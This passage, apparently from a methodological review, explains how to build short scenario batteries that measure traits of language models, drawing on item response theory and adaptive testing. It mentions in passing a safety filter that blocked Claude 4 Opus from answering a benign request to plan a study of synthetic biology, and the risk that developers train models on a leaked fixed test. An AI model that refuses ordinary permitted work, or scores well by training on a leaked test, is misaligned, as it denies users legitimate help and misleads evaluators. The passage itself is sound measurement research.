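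Scenarios on which people agree have a different weakness, because they may measure how well a model understands social norms. Even some of the strongest models went against a clear human majority in 15–20% of cases. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the annotators preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking. Smaller models did considerably worse, and where the human majority was below 90%, their agreement with it was often only slightly above chance. If a developer used such scenarios to compare checkpoints, a better understanding of norms could look like a change in the model's impulsiveness.

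STAR also compares the models' advice with their ratings of the statements behind it, using only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that an obvious right answer wouldn't hide a model's own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the writer made the impulsive option. It is fairer to compare the models with each other. On all four traits, models that rated themselves higher often didn't give more advice of that kind.

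### Other ways to build a pool

TRAIT has more scenarios than STAR but had less human checking. Lee and colleagues began with the 44-item BFI and a 27-item test of three antisocial traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). GPT-4 expanded the 71 items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then combined each description with five situations from ATOMIC10×, a database of everyday events, to make 8,000 scenarios. Each scenario has four options, two showing more of the trait and two showing less.

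Two psychologists reviewed 200 of the scenarios and correctly identified the options' trait levels 97.5% of the time. This confirms that the options are easy to tell apart, but a well-trained chatbot may never pick an option that obviously shows low conscientiousness. When eight models answered the five scenarios developed from one description, they often chose the high-trait option in two or three of them. A single scenario is therefore a poor measure of a facet, and a builder should write several for each.

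*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) relied more on experts. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios about police work, each with six options, one for each trait in the HEXACO scheme. A language model then produced variations by changing features such as urgency, threat level or time of day. The experts noticed that some options fitted more than one trait, a problem the paper calls trait bleed. The researchers had a judge model rate each option from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted its trait, and sent options that scored below 5 back for rewriting.

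When each option represents a different trait, choosing one means passing over the others, so these scores have the same drawback as the paired statements used to discourage flattering answers. In the test, differences between scenarios explained 38.9% of the variation in choices among personas played by language models, while average differences between personas explained only 3.8%.

A scenario test can instead measure one trait. Golubovich did this for achievement striving in employed people. The items were internally consistent and formed a single factor, and the scores helped predict work performance beyond what measures with less context could predict. It is less clear why such tests work. Freudenstein describes a debate among psychologists over whether people's answers depend on the described situation at all. A builder can test how much a model's choices depend on the scenario by checking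 whether they change when the model sees only the options.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) used open-ended scenarios in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* to test a way of changing a model's traits by altering its internal activations. For each item in a personality inventory, they found the 25 most similar events in ATOMIC10× and had GPT-5.1 write a scenario from each. A program then removed clumsy sentences and near-duplicates and kept the same number of scenarios for every item. Keeping the numbers equal is sensible, because otherwise the items that are easiest to write about would dominate the score.

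The scenarios' embedding similarity to older sets, a measure of how close the texts are in meaning, ranged from about 74% to 91%. The scenarios are therefore about similar things, but one with a single obvious answer can be very close in meaning to one with two reasonable answers. No human annotators checked whether these scenarios had more than one reasonable answer.

| Scenario test | Source of scenarios | Reply | Human checks | Main weakness |
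|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, from Taubenfeld and colleagues | 155 questionnaire statements | Free text, then matched to one of two actions | Three annotators on every scenario | Measures advice under a forced choice |
| TRAIT, from Lee and colleagues | 71 inventory items and a database of events | Four options | Two psychologists on 200 scenarios | Sensitive to the order of options |
| Police scenarios, from Yost and colleagues | 20 scenarios by experts, with variations | Six options, one per trait | Two experts on 30 scenarios | Traits compete for each choice |
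| Steering scenarios, from Blas and colleagues | Inventory items and a database of events | Free text beginning "I would" | None on the scenarios | Similarity in meaning is weak evidence of validity |

STAR is the best of these to copy for a short battery. Having three readers per scenario is feasible for a pool of a few hundred, and because each scenario is linked to a statement, the builder can see which facets the pool covers.

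### Choosing the form of the reply

Multiple choice lets a program read the answer and gives every model the same options. Models also refuse less often. The eight models that Lee and colleagues tested refused about 54% of BFI questions when they could reply freely and 31% when they had to choose an option. For TRAIT's Big Five scenarios, the figures were 3% and 0%.

The drawback is that about a third of the answers to these scenarios changed when the researchers swapped the high-trait and low-trait options. That is lower than the 62% that changed on the BFI when they reversed its response scale, but high enough to distort a short test. Rewording the question changed about a quarter of the answers on both tests, so the scenario format did not reduce that problem. The eight models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may answer more consistently.

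A free-text reply avoids the list of options and is closer to what users see, but the surrounding wording can still turn it into a self-description. Blas and colleagues started every reply with "I would", so the model was predicting what it would do. In STAR, the model gives a user advice, which chatbots really do. However, a model that urges users to stand up for themselves may itself back down at the first objection, so a developer who wants to measure the model's own assertiveness needs scenarios in which the user pushes back.

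Free replies often don't commit to one action. In early trials, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that most models frequently said both courses were possible. The researchers therefore added an instruction to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. Even then, the judge could not identify a choice in 4% of replies, which the researchers left out of the scores.

Forcing a commitment is reasonable when the trait concerns which course a model favours, and users do sometimes insist on a clear answer. But if a model hedges in most replies, the score describes its behaviour in a situation its users rarely create. The length limit would also ruin any scenario meant to measure verbosity or enthusiasm. A developer can avoid both problems by letting the model reply naturally first, recording whether it hedges, and then asking for a single recommendation in a second message. This requires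 an extra call per run, but hedging is worth measuring anyway.

STAR and the police scenarios both stop after one reply. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite other research suggesting that tendencies persist in longer exchanges, while Yost and colleagues regard measuring longer conversations as an open problem. A model's first reply changes what a real user would say next, so two models soon face different situations. Scripting the user's messages keeps them the same for every model, but the second message may fit some replies badly. For a short battery, single messages are the sensible default, with a scripted follow-up for traits such as deference that show mainly under pressure.

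### Judges and human raters

A judge model is much cheaper than human raters, and large batteries leave little alternative. STAR, for example, has about 1.1 million replies (25 models × 2,262 scenarios × 20 runs). How far to trust the judge depends on the task.

STAR uses a simple task for the judge, which reads the user's message, the reply and descriptions of the two actions, then answers 1, 2 or neither. The judge doesn't rate the reply's quality, so it has less opportunity to favour a particular developer's style. The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen replies by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. But the sample had only about four replies per model, so the check could easily miss errors caused by one model's way of writing.

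Model judges are less trustworthy when they give ratings. Yost and colleagues had a psychologist, a patrol officer and two judge models rate 30 scenarios from 1 to 5. For realism, the human experts gave an average of 3.83, Claude gave 4.10, and GPT-4o mini gave 5.00, as it did on eight of the nine quality criteria. Another OpenAI model had written the scenarios, which may have contributed to GPT-4o mini's high ratings. A judge that gives nearly everything the top score can't help a builder choose between scenarios, so people should decide which ones to keep.

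For traits that show in the manner of a reply, the judge has to give a rating, and it will rate more consistently if each score corresponds to something visible in the text. The judge should also see the scenario. During their large search for good settings, Blas and colleagues used a simple classifier that read only the reply, which they acknowledge amounts to measuring behaviour through style. For the final comparison they switched to GPT-5.1, which could see the context.

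*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) offers another method for scoring longer texts. One model breaks the text into short statements of what the writer values. A second classifies each statement as supporting or opposing a given value, and the score is the average. On test items, the second model was 90% accurate on relevance and 91.5% accurate on direction. The method is useful when nobody can list the possible actions in advance, but for a scenario with two clear courses of action, it adds a step that can introduce errors.

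### Balancing the scenarios

Scenarios, like questionnaire statements, need controls for response bias, but the biases are different. In a scenario, a model may favour the first option, the label A, or whatever the user seems to want.

For multiple choice, the tester should put the high-trait option in each position equally often. This needs no extra runs if each scenario is already run 20 times. In a free-reply scenario, the user's message mentions one course of action first and may favour it, so the tester should also vary which course comes first and which one the message favours.

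The judge's instructions need the same care. STAR's published prompt always puts the action opposing the statement first, so even a slight bias toward the first action would shift every scenario's score away from its statement. These shifts would partly cancel out in the trait scores, because supporting a reverse-keyed statement indicates less of the trait, but shuffling the actions would prevent a consistent shift in the first place.

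If the extraverted course of action is always the kinder or more adventurous one, the score will partly measure kindness or a taste for adventure, and shuffling can't fix that. The builder should make the high-trait course more appealing in about half of the scenarios and less appealing in the rest.

### Extraversion as two scenarios

The TIPI's two extraversion items describe opposite ends of the trait. One scenario can cover both ends, so the two invented items below cover different facets.

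The first item is about seeking company. A user writes that their team is going out for dinner on Friday, that they could join in or spend a quiet evening at home, and that they are leaning towards staying in. They ask which to do, and the instructions require a single recommendation. A reply scores 1 if it recommends dinner and 0 if it recommends staying at home. The tester writes four versions, which vary the course mentioned first and the course the user is leaning towards, and runs each one five times. One model might recommend dinner this often:

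| | Dinner mentioned first | Home mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| User leans towards dinner | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| User leans towards home | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The model's score is 12/20 = .60. It recommended dinner in nine of ten runs when the user leaned that way and in three of ten when the user didn't, so it was strongly influenced by what the user seemed to want. The order mattered less: the model recommended dinner seven times in one order and five in the other. A tester who used only the top row would have scored the model at .90.

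The second item is about enthusiasm in the model's own replies. A user writes, "I ran my first 10k this morning. How many days should I rest before I run again?" There are no options, no length limit and no instruction to commit. The judge scores the reply as follows:

- 0 if it answers the question without reacting to the run
- 1 if it acknowledges the run in a few neutral words
- 2 if it reacts with clear enthusiasm
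- 3 if it also invites more conversation, for instance by asking how the run went

Length doesn't count, so a long recovery plan that ignores the achievement scores 0. If 20 replies get four 0s, eight 1s, six 2s and two 3s, the total is 26 out of a possible 60, for a score of .43. People should also score some of each model's replies, without knowing which model wrote them.

Averaging the .60 and the .43 would be premature. One item measures the advice a model gives and the other measures its own manner, and they may rank models differently, as Contreras's two formats did. The second item could also measure agreeableness, since congratulating someone is kind as well as outgoing. To check, the builder can show a reply that scores 3 to a few people who don't know the intended trait and ask them to describe its writer. If most of them answer "friendly" or "kind", the item needs rewriting.

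## How to select the scenarios that carry the most information

A builder who has three readers check every scenario, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, might finish with a pool of 300. A battery about as short as the TIPI has room for ten. To choose them, the builder runs the whole pool several times on each model in a calibration sample, the group of models whose replies supply the statistics for selection.

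### What makes a scenario useless

A scenario can't help rank models if they all reply the same way, or if each model's replies change so much from run to run that the averages are nearly equal. Sometimes models differ consistently, but for a reason unrelated to the trait.

The table gives an invented example of each problem, plus a scenario that works. In each scenario, a user asks for advice. A model's score is the share of its 20 replies that recommend the more extraverted course of action. The numbers in brackets are the four models' average scores on the rest of the pool.

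| The user asks whether to | Model A (.20) | Model B (.40) | Model C (.60) | Model D (.80) | Standard deviation between models | Correlation with the rest of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say hello to a new colleague | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .00 | None |
| Call a friend or send a text | .45 | .55 | .55 | .45 | .05 | .00 |
| Go to a party with a slight cold | .90 | .10 | .10 | .90 | .40 | .00 |
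| Join the team for dinner or stay in | .10 | .30 | .70 | .90 | .32 | .99 |

The differences between models on the phone call could be due to chance, because the average of 20 evenly split replies has a standard error of .11. The party divides the models more than any other scenario, and each model answers it fairly consistently. But models A and D, the least and most extraverted, give the same advice, so the scenario probably measures caution about infection. Ranking the scenarios by disagreement between models would put the party first. Correlation with the rest of the pool shows that the dinner is a better choice, provided that most of the pool measures extraversion.

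Scenario writers can look for such unwanted influences before they have many models to test. Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for questionnaires meant for people in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*. An extravert may disagree with "I like attending social events" because she already has plenty of friends, and they call a factor like this a mediator. They had language models list mediators and then answer each item as 500 invented people, each with a short profile that included one mediator. They kept the items whose answers still correlated best with answers to established items for the same trait. When tested on answers from real people, the chosen sets ranked in the top 1% of all possible selections for the Big Five and in the top 13% for two other schemes.

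A builder can apply the same idea to scenarios by writing two versions of the party, one where the user has a cold and one where the user is well. If the advice depends more on the cold than on which model gives it, the builder should drop the scenario.

### Item information

Psychologists combine these considerations in a single number, item information, which is how much an item reduces uncertainty about the trait at a given trait level. It comes from item response theory, which models the chance of each reply as a function of the respondent's trait level. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a high-trait reply is

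$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the trait level, usually in standard deviations from the average respondent. The difficulty *b* is the trait level at which both replies are equally likely. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the probability changes around that level. The information is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(1 - P)$$

The term P(1 − P) is largest when P is .5 and close to zero when the reply is almost certain, because a predictable reply adds little information. But an unpredictable reply is informative only if a small change in the trait would shift the odds, so the formula also includes the square of the discrimination. The next table applies the formula to three scenarios with invented values of *a* and *b*.

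| Scenario | *a* | *b* | P at level 0 | Information at level 0 | Information at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the team for dinner | 2 | 0 | .50 | 1.00 | .01 |
| Call a friend or send a text | 0.5 | 0 | .50 | .06 | .04 |
| Sing first at a karaoke night | 2 | 3 | .002 | .01 | 1.00 |

For a model of average extraversion, answers to the dinner and phone call scenarios are equally hard to predict, but one dinner answer gives as much information about extraversion as 16 phone call answers. Nearly all average models advise against going first at karaoke, so that scenario looks uninformative if the builder tests it only on them. It would be the best of the three for comparing two extremely extraverted models.

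Information from different scenarios adds up, as long as the replies are related only through the trait, and the total determines the standard error of the estimated trait level:

$$SE(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

Ten scenarios as informative as the dinner have a total information of 10, which gives a standard error of 1/√10 = 0.32 standard deviations. Ten as uninformative as the phone call have a total of 0.625 and a standard error of 1.26, which is larger than the typical difference between models.

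The best ten scenarios therefore depend on which models the tester will compare. A developer tracking one model through 40 checkpoints wants scenarios with difficulties near that model's usual level, because they reveal small changes. Someone ranking models from many companies needs a wider range of difficulties and will measure each model a little less precisely.

*Raising the Bar* (2024) uses the same formula to choose test questions about models' values, and counts a reply as correct if it conforms to human values. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends a simpler version of the model to scores anywhere between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating. The expected score replaces P, and a noise term replaces the discrimination. With a graded rubric, such as the one from 0 to 3 for enthusiasm about the 10k run, each boundary between neighbouring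 grades works rather like a yes-or-no scenario with its own difficulty, so a graded scenario can be informative over a wider range of trait levels.

When a battery measures several traits, a scenario can provide a different amount of information about each one, and may also be informative about a mixture of them. If a model congratulates the runner, for example, the estimates of both its extraversion and its agreeableness rise, but it's unclear which trait is responsible. The builder therefore has to choose scenarios that together reduce the uncertainty about all the traits, which usually means pairing a scenario like this one with others that separate the two traits.

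These formulas need good estimates of *a* and *b*, and there are few models to estimate them from. Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination. Balkır and colleagues calculate it directly from the average score of the calibration models, so a scenario with an average of .75 has a difficulty of ln(.25/.75) = −1.1. They estimate one noise term for a whole set of items rather than a separate discrimination for each, and remove any item on which weaker models tend to beat stronger ones. Their calibration data cover 68 combinations of model and temperature, but only 17 different models. With so few models, some scenarios will have a high estimated discrimination by chance, so it's safer to move each estimate part of the way towards the pool's average before ranking the scenarios.

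### Dividing replies between scenarios and runs

The information formula counts every reply as independent evidence about the trait, but repeating a scenario doesn't average out its peculiarities. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how many scenarios to use and how often to run each.

The answer depends on three variances. One is the variance between models in the trait itself. Another comes from the interaction between model and scenario, which is how far a model's usual reply to a scenario departs from what its trait level would lead us to expect. The last is the variance between runs. With *s* scenarios and *r* runs of each, reliability is

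$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{model}}{\sigma^2_{model} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{model \times scenario}}{s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{run}}{s\,r}}$$

Suppose these variances are .01, .04 and .10 for replies that score 0 or 1. The numbers are invented, but a model that gave its usual reply nearly nine times in ten would have a run variance of about .10. That is close to the consistency in STAR. The table shows three ways to allocate 200 replies per model.

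| Scenarios | Runs of each | Error variance from scenarios | Error variance from runs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | .0040 | .0005 | .69 |
| 50 | 4 | .0008 | .0005 | .88 |
| 200 | 1 | .0002 | .0005 | .93 |

The error from runs is the same in each row because it depends only on the total number of replies. The error from scenarios falls as the number of scenarios rises, so the tester should use as many different scenarios as possible. The main drawback is that running each scenario only once gives no estimate of the run variance. Running 100 scenarios twice provides one, and the reliability is still .92.

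With only ten scenarios, even unlimited runs would give a reliability of .01/.014 = .71. But a battery this short doesn't need many runs. Four runs of each scenario would give a reliability of .61, with a fifth as many runs in total as twenty of each.

Better scenarios can raise the limit on reliability. Suppose the ten best in the pool produce twice as much variance between models (.02) and half as much interaction (.02) as average scenarios. With 20 runs of each, their reliability is .02/(.02 + .002 + .0005) = .89, about the same as that of 50 average scenarios. For a battery of ten, careful selection therefore improves reliability more than any number of extra runs, although the gain estimated from the calibration sample will be too large.

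Real models do seem to have large interactions of this kind. In AdAEM, a system for testing models' values, GLM-4 gave security high priority in questions about philosophy and belief, but less in questions about technology. A ten-question battery with eight questions about technology would understate the priority GLM-4 gives to security overall.

### Choosing ten scenarios from 300

There are about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to choose ten scenarios from 300, so no builder can try them all. The simplest shortcut is to calculate each scenario's information at the trait level of interest and take the top ten. When estimates of discrimination are too uncertain for this, the builder can instead rank scenarios by their correlation with the average of all the others. Balkır and colleagues do this for one of the fixed subsets they compare with their own method.

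Ranking ignores overlap between the chosen scenarios. If team dinners work well, the top ten may include four of them, and the battery will give too much weight to a liking for team dinners. Ranking can also favour a response bias. If the user leans towards the extraverted option in most of the pool's scenarios, the pool's average partly measures how readily a model goes along with the user, and the scenarios that share this bias correlate best with that average. Selecting questionnaire items for alpha went wrong in the same way.

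Quotas prevent the worst imbalances. For extraversion, the builder might allow at most four scenarios from each of three facets. Half of the battery should be forward-keyed, meaning that going along with the user shows more of the trait, and half should be reverse-keyed. This balance has to hold in the final selection as well as in the pool. Lim and colleagues made half of their generated items reverse-keyed but then took the highest-ranked items for each trait, which can easily upset the balance. If a facet has no good scenarios, quotas force the builder to include a bad one. Setting a minimum level of information for every scenario shows the builder where this happens, and the builder can then write more scenarios for that facet.

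#### Expected information gain

A more exact way to handle overlap is to ask how much each candidate would add to the scenarios already in the battery. Let Z be whatever the tester wants to know, such as a model's trait levels, and let H be entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The expected information gain from scenario *s* is

$$EIG(s) = H(Z) - E\left[H(Z \mid \text{reply to } s)\right]$$

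The second term is the average uncertainty that would remain after the reply. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) separates the uncertainty that more data would remove from the randomness that would remain regardless. Expected information gain counts only the removable part. A scenario on which every model's reply is a coin toss has a gain of zero, even though nobody can predict the reply.

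In an invented example, a model is either extraverted or introverted and either assertive or timid, with all four combinations equally likely. Two scenarios measure extraversion. In each, an extraverted model gives the high-trait reply 90% of the time and an introverted one 10%. A third scenario measures assertiveness, with rates of 80% for an assertive model and 20% for a timid one. Individually, each extraversion scenario provides 0.53 bits and the assertiveness scenario 0.28, so ranking scenarios by these values would select both extraversion scenarios first. But once the battery includes one of them, the other adds only 0.21 bits. The assertiveness scenario still adds 0.28, so it should be chosen second.

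*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) gives a procedure, designed for surveys of people, for building a fixed set of questions this way. A language model predicts how each persona in a list would answer every question, and the procedure treats a new respondent as one of the personas without knowing which. A builder of model tests could replace the personas with the calibration models, whose replies to every scenario are already recorded. With quotas added, the steps are as follows.

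```
battery = empty
repeat until the battery holds 10 scenarios:
    for each scenario s still in the pool:
        skip s if the quota for its facet or its key is full
        skip s if its information is below the minimum
        gain(s) = uncertainty about the trait, given the battery
                  - expected uncertainty, given the battery and s
    stop if no scenario remains to compare
    add the scenario with the largest gain to the battery
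return the battery
```

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it adds the best scenario at each step and never removes one. It can therefore miss two scenarios that are useful only together. Wang, Wu and Zeevi explain that finding the best set for certain would take far too long. The greedy method is the usual compromise. They also note that a fixed set is usually less efficient than an adaptive test, which chooses each item based on the answers so far, but may work better when the underlying assumptions are wrong.

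One of those assumptions is that a respondent's answers are independent once we know which persona it matches. Two versions of the team dinner violate this assumption, because a model that reacts unusually to one will react the same way to the other. The procedure would count the second version as new evidence, so the builder should remove near-duplicates beforehand. A greater danger is that the new models the battery is meant to test may not resemble any model in the calibration sample, in which case the estimated gains would be wrong for them.

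#### Searching whole batteries

Other methods compare complete batteries instead of adding one scenario at a time. A genetic algorithm starts with about 200 random batteries of ten scenarios. It scores each battery by a criterion such as its correlation with the scenarios left out, keeps the best, and makes new batteries by combining parts of two good ones and occasionally swapping in a random scenario. The batteries usually stop improving after a few hundred rounds. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni used a genetic algorithm in 2010 to produce a 181-item inventory that recovers people's scores on 203 scales from eight longer inventories. His criterion balanced the accuracy of the recovered scores against a penalty for every extra item.

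Ant colony search, another method for shortening human tests, draws many batteries at random, then raises the weight of each scenario that appeared in the best ones so that later draws are more likely to include it. The weights also fade over time, so scenarios that stop appearing in the best batteries become less likely to be drawn. Batteries can be scored on several goals at once, such as reliability, balanced keying and agreement with an outside measure.

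Both methods handle overlap well because they score whole batteries, and a battery with four scenarios about team dinners scores badly. They can still settle on a mediocre battery if a few scenarios score well early, and two searches with different random starts may return different results. The builder should repeat the search several times and prefer scenarios that keep appearing. A search over many thousands of batteries can also easily find one that fits a small calibration sample by luck. These methods come from research with hundreds or thousands of human respondents. With 25 models, greedy selection under quotas is safer and easier to check by hand.

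### Writing questions that divide models

Selection only helps if the pool contains scenarios that models answer differently, and many general questions get the same answer from every model. *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses models to write questions on which other models' answers will differ. The questions concern the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and achievement. Models all agree that "Fairness should be promoted", so that statement is of little use, but their answers are more likely to differ on whether to allow overworking.

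The score for a question is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far several probability distributions are from their average. If one model expresses a value in 90% of its replies and another in 10%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the shares are 60% and 40%, it is 0.03 bits. If both models express the value half the time, the divergence is zero, however much their individual replies vary. In theory, run-to-run noise therefore doesn't raise the score, but the system estimated the score from very few replies, with only one sampled reply per model in the step that rewrites a question.

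The search in *AdAEM* starts from 1,535 general topics and runs for 1,500 rounds. Each round begins by choosing the topic with the highest value of

$$Q_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln B}{C_i}}$$

where *Q* is the average score of the topic's questions so far, *C* is the number of times the search has visited the topic, and *B* is the total number of rounds. The second part is a bonus for topics the search has rarely tried. A model then writes three new questions on the topic, four cheap models help to refine them, and nine models, five of them stronger, provide the final score. With additional searches using two reasoning models, this produced 12,310 questions.

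The researchers measure a model's values by asking for its stance on each question and its three main reasons, and GPT-4o classifies each reason by which of the ten values it expresses. A model's final score on a value is how often it expresses that value more strongly than the models it is compared with. On this measure, the system separated four models that looked much alike on older tests. Social scientists also rated its questions 31.6% better at revealing differences in values than general questions written by people.

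The evidence that these differences reflect stable values is weaker. When the researchers instructed o3-mini to favour a value, its score on that value rose by 31% and its scores on opposing values fell by 58%. So the test responds to a large, deliberate change in behaviour, but this result, like the correlations from personas, doesn't show that the test can rank models in their default state.

They also divided the questions at random into five parts and report an alpha of .90 across the parts, which they take as a sign that the results don't depend on the number of questions. But the alpha suggests that the results do depend on it. Each part has about 2,460 questions, and an alpha of .90 implies that two parts correlate at only about .64. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten questions picked at random would have a reliability of less than .01. This estimate is rough because the scores come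 from comparisons between models instead of simple averages. Still, a few questions from a large set aren't necessarily informative just because a search produced them.

With more rounds of search, the top 100 questions score higher but cover fewer topics, and the paper advises considering this trade-off when setting the search budget. To maintain coverage, someone building a short battery could fix the number of questions per facet from the start.

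### Ranking scenarios by disagreement

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement on a much larger scale, to find gaps and contradictions in model specifications rather than to measure traits. These specifications are the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The researchers reasoned that models will behave differently where a specification is unclear.

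The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, one of three models wrote a user message that forces a choice between the two values, along with two variants in which the user strongly favours one side. In one example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph claiming, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. More than 410,000 scenarios remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts.

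Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and a judge model placed each real reply on the scale. Zhang and colleagues found that scores were often inconsistent when they asked for a number without such a scale. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 scores, took the larger result of the scenario's two values, and set the threshold at 1.5. Scores can reach that threshold only if at least two models are three or more points apart.

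In a subset of about 300,000 sufficiently distinct scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement. To thin these out, the researchers repeatedly picked the scenario whose text was least similar to those already chosen, giving extra weight to disagreement, and ended with 43,960. This helps avoid near-duplicates, but it also tends to pick unusual scenarios. In a battery of ten, one very odd scenario could greatly affect the score.

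Selecting scenarios by how much models disagreed worked well. All five OpenAI models fell short of OpenAI's own specification in 5.1% of the scenarios on which they disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of random scenarios. The disagreements also followed some consistent patterns, with Claude models tending to stress ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency.

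The same method has two weaknesses for measuring a trait. The judge's instructions contain only one reply per model, so the standard deviation includes variation between runs. If 12 identical copies of a model were each equally likely to give a reply that scores 1 or 5, their scores would pass the threshold 96% of the time. The instructions also label each reply with the model's name, which could influence the judge.

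With several runs of each scenario, a builder can remove the noise by subtraction:

$$\sigma^2_{between} = s^2_{averages} - \frac{\sigma^2_{run}}{r}$$

If the models' averages over four runs have a variance of .09 and the run variance is .20 (invented figures), run-to-run variation accounts for .20/4 = .05 of the .09. The variance between models is the remaining .04, less than half of the original figure.

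A real disagreement between models may also have nothing to do with the trait, and more runs won't fix that. On biological topics, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often differed because a separate safety filter was blocking replies from Opus, even to a request for a plan to study synthetic biology. In a test of helpfulness or caution, that scenario would mainly detect the filter. The builder should record refusals separately and check whether a few topics account for most of the disagreement.

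Newer models may also disagree on different scenarios, so the pool needs new replies from time to time. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports a more manageable design, with 1,440 replies to value conflicts from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. With a pool of that size, a builder can give every scenario to every model, which is necessary for calculating how each scenario correlates with the rest.

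When building a short battery, disagreement between models is most useful as an inexpensive first filter. With 300 scenarios, ten models and four runs of each, the first round takes 12,000 replies. If 180 of the scenarios show no difference between models beyond run-to-run noise, the builder can set them aside and use the remaining budget to test more models on the other 120. The builder should then choose among those 120 by how well each scenario tracks the trait, rather than how sharply it divides the models.

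## What fixed and adaptive short tests have achieved with language models

A tester with a calibrated pool of scenarios can shorten a test in two ways. A fixed short form gives every model the same ten scenarios. In an adaptive test, a program picks each scenario based on the model's answers so far, so two models may get different ones. Researchers have tried both on language models, but mostly to measure abilities such as maths and common-sense reasoning.

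### One adaptive cycle

The program repeatedly estimates the trait, chooses the next item, updates the estimate and checks whether to stop. In an invented example, extraversion can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Before the test, the program gives these levels probabilities of .05, .25, .40, .25 and .05. The estimate is their weighted average, 0, with a standard deviation of 0.95.

The program starts with a scenario that is informative at level 0, such as the team dinner, which has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0. Models at the five levels would recommend dinner with probabilities of .02, .12, .50, .88 and .98. The model being tested recommends it. The program multiplies the probability of each level by the chance of that reply at that level, then rescales the products to add up to 1. For level 1, the product is .25 × .88 = .22. The five products add up to .50, so the new probability of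 level 1 is .22 / .50 = .44. The estimate rises to 0.57, and its standard deviation falls to 0.76.

Next, the program calculates how informative each unused scenario would be at the current estimate of 0.57. Singing first at karaoke, with a difficulty of 3, has an information value of only 0.03. Giving a speech at a friend's birthday, with a difficulty of 1 and the same discrimination, has a value of 0.84, so the program chooses the speech. The model advises against it, which lowers the estimate to 0.28 and the standard deviation to 0.66. The program repeats these steps until the standard deviation reaches a target or the budget runs out.

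*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATLAS that works in much the same way. Every model gets the same first question. ATLAS then picks each question at random from the five most informative ones, so that it doesn't keep using the same few. It asks at least 30 questions, then stops once the standard error is small enough or it reaches 500.

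### Comparability, exposure and calibration

Comparing two models on a fixed form only requires averaging each model's scores. In an adaptive test, the averages mean little, because the program gives more extraverted models higher-difficulty scenarios, so both models may give the high-trait reply about half the time. The comparison then depends entirely on the item statistics, which have to be right for both models.

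A fixed form is easier to leak or train on, since a developer only has to prepare a model for ten scenarios. ATLAS gave each question to fewer than 12% of the models on average, and the overlap between tests was 11–23%. But this protection requires a large pool of questions, and it doesn't cover the first question, which every model gets.

Both methods require calibration, but an adaptive test uses the item statistics at every step, so errors in them affect its results more. Calibration also takes many evaluations. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their adaptive method makes up for these only after about 70 model evaluations, though a smaller project could break even sooner. If a developer calibrates 300 scenarios on 25 models and then uses ten per checkpoint, each checkpoint saves 290/300 of a full evaluation, so the savings exceed the calibration after 26 checkpoints. The developer with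 40 checkpoints would save evaluations overall with either a fixed or an adaptive test.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, reduce this cost by predicting a question's difficulty from its text, which they call amortized calibration. Across 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties worked about as well as those estimated from models' answers. The method doesn't predict discrimination, and adding a discrimination parameter for each question didn't improve results on their data from 172 models. They suspect this is because they had too few models. If so, a builder with 25 models should be very cautious about ranking scenarios by estimated discrimination.

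More informative answers can partly make up for a shortage of models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026) found that adding models that report the probability of each answer improved item statistics more efficiently than adding models that give only right or wrong answers. This could help with multiple-choice scenarios, though many reasoning models don't provide these probabilities directly.

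### How short ability tests can be

Two earlier projects reduced ability tests to fixed subsets of questions. TinyBenchmarks (2024) grouped similar questions and kept about 100 per test, while metabench (2025) searched repeatedly for small, stable subsets.

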